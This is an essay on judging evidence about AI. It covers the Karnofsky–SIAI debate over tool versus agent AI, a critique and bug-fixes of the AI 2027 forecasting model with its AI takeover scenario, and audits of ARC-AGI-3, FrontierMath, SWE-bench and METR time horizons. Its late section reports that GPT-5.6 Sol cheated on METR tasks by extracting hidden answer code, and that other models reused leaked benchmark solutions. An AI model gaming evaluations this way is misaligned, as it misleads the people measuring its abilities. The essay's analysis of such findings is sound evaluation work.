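Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, looked into SIAI because donors kept asking about it. In June 2010 GiveWell wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that SIAI was not a strong choice for donors. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff. He told them he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity, but he doubted that their work would prevent it. He gave this doubt little weight because he knew little about AI. It mattered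 more to him that famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored SIAI's arguments, and that the well-placed people he knew shared his doubts.

In response, SIAI named the investor Peter Thiel, who had supplied about $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised in the past year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to SIAI's ideas. He found none and became a donor.

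A failed search for rebuttals is better evidence for an argument than silence, because somebody asked for objections. But people who first hear an argument in conversation rarely have a worked-out rebuttal, even if one exists. If an unsound argument would survive a few days of such conversations 70% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, the failed search favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Tallinn also judged the rebuttals himself, and someone else might have thought one of them was good.

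Karnofsky telephoned Tallinn in May. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said that he had limited knowledge of SIAI's research output and valued SIAI mainly for pointing out the problem. He said that as a lifelong programmer who had met the staff, he could vouch that they were very intelligent. SIAI had therefore cited Tallinn's support in answer to a doubt about whether its research would help, a question he had hardly looked into. His search had mainly concerned whether AI was dangerous, which Karnofsky already accepted.

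Dario Amodei, later one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, was on the same call. Tallinn had compared SIAI's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what anyone expected that trying to defuse it would set it off. He found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they probably would not apply to whatever happened.

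Karnofsky wanted SIAI to prove itself by doing something many people had tried and few had managed. He argued that if its staff had rare insights into AGI, they should be able to earn patents or sell a better speech-recognition or translation program along the way. SIAI replied that publishing useful knowledge about AGI might help somebody build an unsafe AGI first. Tallinn said nobody would demand that a cure for a terminal illness also have some other use. Karnofsky's test has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it is a fair test of SIAI's claim to unusual ability, because an outsider can judge a working product without judging the theory behind it.

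### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's best-known objection grew out of the emails that followed the call. He asked why a powerful AI would have to act at all. A program could calculate what would happen if someone took a given action and then print the answer, much as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one without driving the car. Tallinn admitted he had not considered this scenario, but soon replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple second program that would repeatedly query it for the best next step towards some goal and carry out that step. His example was a program that queries the AI about which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere.

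Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, mainly because its owner could use it to seize power. But he thought research on friendly goals would do little to reduce that danger. Tallinn conceded that the research probably wouldn't help once such a machine existed, though it might help somebody build a safe AI first. Within a week the two men had narrowed their disagreement to which kind of machine was likely to come first.

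Karnofsky (2012) raised three main objections to SIAI in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a long post on the forum where SIAI's supporters gathered. One was that SIAI's publications assumed AGI would be an "agent", which calculates the best action and carries it out, even though almost all existing software could run as a "tool", which calculates the best action and explains it to a person. He argued that SIAI was encouraging the more dangerous design by preparing to build a safe agent.

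Karnofsky also objected that SIAI's plan would probably fail even if everything went as SIAI hoped. He imagined that SIAI had built a vastly superhuman AI, written an apparently airtight argument that the AI's goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most capable people check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe at over 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted another forum member, Wei Dai, who had pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that are wrong or prove the wrong thing. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.

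He also thought that SIAI's scenario required many separate things to happen. Before AGI arrived, ordinary software might change the world, or people's understanding of intelligence, so much that theories written in 2012 would be useless. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or unimportant.

The rest of the post was about SIAI as an organisation, and a layperson could check much of it. In 2009 a thief took $118,803 from SIAI, about 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky found no public statement by SIAI's most prominent supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that endorsed its specific views, and from their talks he thought they disagreed with it. He also saw no evidence that SIAI's staff were unusually rational, although they were preparing to train other people in rationality. He concluded that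 withholding money from SIAI would probably serve its mission better than donating.

### What SIAI conceded

Karnofsky had shown a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's new executive director. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but ones SIAI had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky published this reply at the top of his post and counted it in SIAI's favour, since an organisation that admits a problem is more likely to fix it.

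In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser also wrote that when he became director and phoned SIAI's advisers, most of them said nobody from SIAI had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. SIAI had since consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. In the discussion of his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser acknowledged that SIAI still had no audited accounts and said it was hiring a bookkeeper to make an audit possible. These admissions are strong evidence that the complaints about management were right, because SIAI had every reason to deny the complaints if it could.

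SIAI conceded less on tools and agents. Yudkowsky answered that the hard part was getting the mathematics of a safe system right, and that calling the system a tool did not make this much easier, though he did not completely deny that tools might be safer. A systems administrator in the same discussion made a more concrete point: when he writes a program that reliably answers a question, he soon lets it act on the answer so that it stops interrupting him. Karnofsky had considered people who would launch an agent to gain power, and had replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety research too. That reply does not cover the administrator, who was busy rather than reckless and might well have used a safe design if somebody had handed him one. AI companies have since done what he described, moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks.

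Hundreds of people could reply to Karnofsky, and SIAI could later disown any of their replies. He therefore promised to read up to 50,000 words of responses, provided that SIAI's director or most of its board endorsed them. Muehlhauser designated three pieces totaling 13,940 words. A critic without GiveWell's audience could not count on that much attention, but any critic can ask a group which of its supporters' arguments it will defend.

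Critics easily confuse a group's views with those of its supporters. Many of SIAI's admirers told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that for some time he had thought this argument was his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters. But SIAI's staff had told him in 2011 that they rejected it too.

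The two sides kept talking, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about who was doing what. He had earlier advised donors to withhold money, but by 2016 he was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, which funded MIRI. Open Philanthropy still doubted the research, so this change is only weak evidence that his objections to SIAI's theory were mistaken.

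### Who read AI 2027 before publication

Karnofsky could criticize SIAI's argument but had no calculation to check. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding in early 2027, speed up their own development and become superintelligent within about a year. It has two endings, and in the one the authors thought more likely, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The authors also published several supporting forecasts, including a model of when AI would be able to automate programming. They released the model's code, so critics had a calculation to check.

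The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Some saw only parts of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting grand claims about AI, said he had read a small part in draft, and the authors replied that they had sent him the whole website. Both statements can be true, so the number of people who receive a draft is weak evidence of how closely anyone read it.

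Reviewers also had far more time to examine the story than the model. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he wrote the first draft of the scenario in early 2024, over a year before publication, and worked on the timelines forecast near the end. Moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting, so the forecast changed the story little and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The model also extended time-horizon results that METR had published only weeks before *AI 2027* came out. Few of the hundreds of reviewers can have had long to examine the model, and approval of the story, even from Bengio, is little evidence that the code was right.

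In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 forecasting model that was almost as long as the model's own description. Titotal, a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, had at first planned to wait for the predictions to fail. But the scenario kept spreading (almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks), so titotal read the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long.

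### A curve that reaches infinity

The model forecasts when an AGI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and projects when that horizon will reach a threshold. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

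The authors considered it about equally likely that growth would be exponential, with every doubling of the horizon taking the same time, or faster than exponential. In the faster case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If T is the length of the first doubling and a is the reduction, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − a) + T(1 − a)² + … = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

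As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T/a. If T is 4.5 months and a is 0.1, the doublings take less than 45 months in total, however many there are. The table compares the two kinds of growth, counting 2,000 hours to a working year and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less than the last |
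|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's threshold) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's threshold) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 | 41 |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 | 44 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but on the faster curve the AI passes it only eight months later. The formula for the 45 months doesn't contain the starting horizon, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether today's AI can do 15 minutes of work or 15 nanoseconds. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, an AI would need 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. A Reddit user had tried this on the full model, which also includes runs with slower growth, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

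The authors replied that this test shortens the starting horizon without also lengthening the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much slower doubling. This is a good answer, because the absurd result comes from combining inconsistent inputs. On the same curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and would reach an infinite horizon after about 163 years.

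But the reply doesn't resolve the problem with the inputs the model used. The curve reaches infinity at T/a, where T is the current doubling time and a is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The model included uncertainty in T but fixed a at 10% in every run that had the faster curve, and titotal could find no good reason for that figure. A reduction of 5% would put infinity at 90 months, and one of 15% would put it at 30. Lifland included uncertainty about the reduction in his next version of the model.

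titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the past about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months then, and the data could not show which was right. By ignoring different data points, each time with a plausible excuse, titotal could also draw curves that predicted a superhuman coder in less than a year, in ten years or never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

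They still defend the faster curve, mostly with arguments that don't depend on the data. An AI better than people at every coding task could do any task a person could, however long it took, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build such an AI with finite computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Lifland adds that long projects all rely on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI good enough for a 1,000-year project should need little more skill to manage a 2,000-year one.

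The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show that growth speeds up soon enough to matter. The original write-up said it was unclear how much the argument supported faster growth in the range the model was forecasting. Lifland's intuition, which he calls weak evidence, is that the effect becomes substantial for projects of weeks to months. He has still concluded that the 45% weight he originally gave to faster growth was too low.

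The authors did abandon another argument, which was that shrinking release delays favoured the faster curve. They had written that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model (seven months for GPT-4, by rumour, and one month for Grok 3). The critique pointed out that shrinking delays make progress look quicker than it is. If an early model was ready seven months before its release and a later one only a month before, more time passed between their completion dates than between their release dates.

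### Where the code and the write-up differed

Some of titotal's other objections were about whether the code did what its authors thought it did. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 when the forecast starts and about 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder exists. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024.

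Lifland traced this to a bug. He had meant the part of the factor above 1 to grow by a constant proportion, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead made the whole factor grow that way, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06. So halfway through every run, AI research went about 60% faster than he intended. Nobody could have noticed the bug by reading only the scenario and the description of the method.

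The model's second and more complicated method began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores and a date when AI would match the best human performance. According to titotal, the simulation did not use that curve because each forecaster had entered his own range of dates. The authors answered that the fit had informed those dates, but agreed that the write-up had not been fully clear. They later dropped RE-Bench from their model.

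A prominent graph on the *AI 2027* website had a similar problem. It showed time horizons rising along a curve that the model had not produced. Each doubling on the curve was 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. Two of the authors, Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, had shared versions of the graph and presented new test results as fitting their prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised, and later found a bug in the graph's code. They added that a typical run of the real model rose more slowly in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better beside it.

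The critic made mistakes as well. The first version of the critique wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving the RE-Bench dates out of their write-up, which listed them in a table. Readers could check that accusation as easily as they could check the model. After the forecasters pointed out the error, titotal corrected the text and apologised for having called the supposed omission a falsehood.

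### How far the forecast moved

The authors had advertised bounties for people who found errors, and they paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The criticism was therefore not entirely unsolicited, but the authors chose neither critic and had no say in what they examined.

They first replied in June 2025 that the critique was not strong enough to shift their overall median significantly, but later edited the reply to say that a significant shift was plausible. By the end of the year they had measured the effect on the time-horizon method, using Lifland's estimates. Fixing the bug in the research speed-up delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the changes that titotal and Johnson prompted, plus a few small ones the authors initiated, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from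 about 55% to about 30%.

In odds, that is a fall from about 1.2 to 1 down to 0.43 to 1. A reader who relied entirely on this method should have changed their mind as much as if they had seen new evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 3 to 1 against. Few reviews justify a change that large. Still, a 30% chance of such a machine within three years of publication would be alarming, and the authors are right that the corrected model doesn't rule out their scenario.

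Lifland's own forecast needed less correction than his model's. When *AI 2027* appeared, his overall median was already 2030 because he expected the factors missing from the model to cause more delays than accelerations. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Both considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year, which is compatible with a later median. The title didn't convey this, so they added an explanation to the website in November 2025. Most of the scenario's readers probably never heard about the corrections to the model, which mattered most to people who had taken it as independent support for the date in the title.

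The two sides still disagree about whether such a model is worth publishing. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a "shoddy toy model", as some readers of *AI 2027* were doing. Lifland answers that nobody can avoid guessing about AGI. A student who starts law school is betting that AGI won't soon make the degree worthless, and Lifland thinks a flawed calculation is a better guide than a feeling. He is right that people have to guess, but if the forecasters choose the curve and most of its numbers by intuition, the calculation largely records their intuition, and readers should trust it about as much as they trust the forecasters. Lifland has agreed that the number of freely chosen values is a reason to distrust the forecast, and he added a warning to the write-up that the forecast relies substantially on judgement.

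### Arguments and dismissals

Yudkowsky's claim that a good argument makes its author's standing irrelevant holds almost perfectly for titotal's critique. Any reader with a spreadsheet can add up the doublings and get the 45 months, and anyone who can run the code can reproduce the nine-month shift. Readers who can't do either still have the forecasters' concessions. Forecasters don't enjoy announcing that a bug distorted their best-known work, so when they do, the bug is almost certainly real. They can also state the size of the error, whereas SIAI could only agree in general terms that Karnofsky had a point about its management.

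The same critic, titotal, also claims in passing that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively without more hardware, will not work. This claim deserves much less weight, because titotal gives no calculation for it and skill at finding bugs in a model is only slight evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Finding the bugs removed part of the support for an early date for a superhuman coder, but it didn't show that one was far off, and titotal declined to offer another forecast.

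Groups that publish their code make this kind of criticism possible. If the AI Futures Project had released only the story, no outsider could have found the bug, and the forecast might have seemed more reliable. Readers who lower their opinion of a group whenever a critic finds a mistake will end up trusting the groups that publish the least. They can judge a group more fairly by weighing its mistakes against how much of its work it let people examine.

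Other criticism gives a reader nothing to check. In 2010 the donor had asked whether he should believe SIAI, and by 2012 he was one of its fiercest opponents. He wrote that it felt "completely ridiculous" to talk about a machine that could quickly improve itself and wipe people out, and that most science fiction avoided the idea because it sounded too implausible. Someone replied that a woolly mammoth might have said the same about humans. The donor would probably have found the idea ridiculous whether or not it was true, so his reaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But in the same message he passed on someone else's suggestion that each improvement an AI makes to itself might be much harder to find than the last, until the search becomes too large for any computer. That suggestion contradicts a particular step in SIAI's argument, and a computer scientist could try to check it.

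## Independent testing of measured claims

Reading the code behind *AI 2027* let titotal find a bug in the forecast, but not determine whether METR had correctly measured the time horizons that went into it. That requires new data, which an independent tester can get by rerunning the AI system, checking the test's questions and answer key, or judging the work the system produced.

A successful re-test supports only the claim that a certain system got a certain score on certain tasks under certain conditions. People who quote the score often leave out the conditions, though these can affect the score as much as the choice of model does.

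### Running the system again

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes tests meant to expose abilities that people have and AI systems lack. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize itself runs AI models on the games instead of relying on scores that companies report.

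In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the programs that show the model the game and pass back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the OpenAI harness, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

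Both scores are genuine. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one for judging what Astra can do with the tools OpenAI built for it. OpenAI had already complained in July about the standard set-up, as used with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An independent tester can therefore underestimate a system by using an unsuitable set-up.

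TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as much as Sol, which is a huge improvement but less than the 13 times the reports implied.

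OpenAI's launch page for Astra quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't. Anyone who treats the 99.9% score as strong evidence of AGI has to believe that a system well short of AGI would be unlikely to score so high, which the people who designed the test don't believe.

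### Auditing the test

Rerunning a flawed test only reproduces its errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again, found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and noted that other major benchmarks had similar error rates.

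The true error rate was far higher. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the set in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

If 42% of the problems had errors and the second reviewers noticed errors in 5%, those reviewers caught about one faulty problem in eight. The comparison is rough, since the set had grown and some corrections may have been minor. But it suggests that these experts did no better than the medical referees who found about 30% of planted errors. Epoch AI had estimated the error rate by asking more reviewers of the same kind, who probably overlooked the same difficult mistakes the first reviewers had.

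The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified has a similar history. Its 500 tasks come from real open-source projects, and each requires a model to fix a bug so that the code passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second check, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests accepted only solutions that included a function with a particular name, which the task description never gave.

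The 59.4% refers only to audited tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, although OpenAI did not audit the tasks that its model usually solved. A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so little room remained to measure progress. Some models had also seen the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or the original programmers' fixes, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so nobody could tell from the total how good a model was.

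OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% were broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has a stake in the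 results, but the tasks are public and anyone can check its verdicts.

### Judging what the system produced

Research has no answer key, so testing whether AI can do it requires someone to judge the results. AI laboratories have mostly judged their own. Anthropic cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions as part of its evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, but a language model decided which sessions succeeded. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but left this claim out of the 81-page document describing Sol's tests and risks.

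In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a more independent method. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, which the AI could not have seen in training or found online, and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and rented processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

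The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. They had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small or hand-picked data, gave them up within hours, and wrote papers about their failure to find anything. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a "huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

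The rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. NeurIPS, the conference both original papers were written for, accepted about 26% of submissions in 2021. Even if the agents were as good as its average author, there would be a 55% chance that both papers were rejected. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. It would have helped if the same reviewers had also graded a paper on the same question by human researchers who hadn't seen the original.

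The reviewers' reasons are stronger evidence than their scores, because other specialists can check those reasons against the material that Kirgis and colleagues released. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, showed most of the same faults. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that these models could not do this kind of research alone in mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up a laboratory's work, since people there can choose the questions and leave the engineering to AI.

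METR examined that second claim at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because making one person faster doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR's outside estimate is more credible than the polls, but readers can't check it, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

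### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can have a result checked much more strictly than this. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in formal notation. A small program, the kernel, then verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anybody with a computer can repeat the check without trusting the author or understanding the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. The remaining risks are a bug in the kernel or an extra assumption the author added, which readers can look for because Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

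The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. Lean's main mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 for convenience, so the statement "there is a number x for which 1/x = 0" has a valid one-line proof in Lean, although it is false in ordinary mathematics. An author can also prove a theorem about objects with contradictory properties, which is trivially true because no such objects exist. A specialist still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but can skip the proof, which is usually far longer. SIAI's plan to prove that an AI was "Friendly" faced the same difficulty.

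OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. When a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a reader needs one specialist to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in the text. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to check the reasoning line by line, and competent authors can miss gaps, as reviewers showed in 2016 when they found some in one of MIRI's proofs. Neither check establishes whether a result is new or important, how much people helped, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. A correct proof of a hard new theorem is excellent evidence that an AI system can produce one. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because mathematics is one of the few kinds of work in which an AI can use a computer to check whether it has succeeded.

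### METR's time horizons

More forecasts of AGI rely on METR's time horizons than on any of these results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR begins by paying skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then has the AI model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve for its probability of success:

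p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon may therefore fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person little more than an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

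The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on easy tasks affect its estimated success on hard ones. In March METR (2026) tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on trivial tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the estimated success on long tasks. METR had just corrected a mistake with a similar effect, a penalty on steep curves in its software. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

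The same analysis tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 h 59 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

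METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few of those. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain. Most reasonable choices give results within METR's published margins of error, which often run from half the estimate to double it.

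The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. In January METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. METR likely overestimated the length of the tasks it ranks as longest, which makes the strongest models look better than they are.

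The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. For the same models, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 when measured with the old task set and every 89 days with the new one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the trend line from older to newer models became steeper.

Outsiders can't fully repeat METR's test because METR keeps most of the tasks private so that companies can't train their models on them. But METR publishes its results and code, so outsiders can redo the statistics. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them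 30, but outside that range difficulty rises about as METR assumed. This makes going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons passed through the easier range as they grew from 3.5 minutes for early GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the growth in that period probably overstates how much the models improved. By the same reasoning, later doublings represent more improvement than they seem to.

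Ordinary peer review could not have settled these questions, because referees of the 2025 paper could have judged its method but not the tasks METR added in 2026 or its figures for models that didn't exist yet. METR posts these figures on its own website as they become ready. Instead of a referee's review, readers have had METR's reports of its own mistakes and enough published data for critics to find others.

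### Cheating and the end of the scale

AI models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

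The highest of these is 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings, and the gap comes entirely from how METR scores cheating. Each scoring rule has a rationale, since a model that cheats has not done the task but might have been able to do it honestly. METR considered none of the three figures robust. OpenAI reviewed them before publication and had the right to block conclusions based on confidential information, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

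METR had already been running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so METR doesn't consider a horizon of 20 or 50 hours from that set reliable.

In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.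 Kirgis and colleagues had found the same weakness with different tasks and judges, which makes it less likely that either result is a product of its method.

### From a measurement to a forecast

In January, one of the 2025 paper's main authors listed conclusions that people had wrongly drawn from it (METR, 2026). He stood by the long-run trend but put little weight on any single model's time horizon. For example, he could not say whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. That uncertainty hardly matters to a forecast spanning several years, because the difference is less than one doubling.

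The doubling rate matters much more. METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, so reaching a month of human work, or 167 hours, would take about five doublings. That would take about 15 months at the rate since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, or about 32 months at the rate since 2019, one every 196 days. METR measured both rates from the same kind of data, and a forecaster has to decide which period is the better guide.

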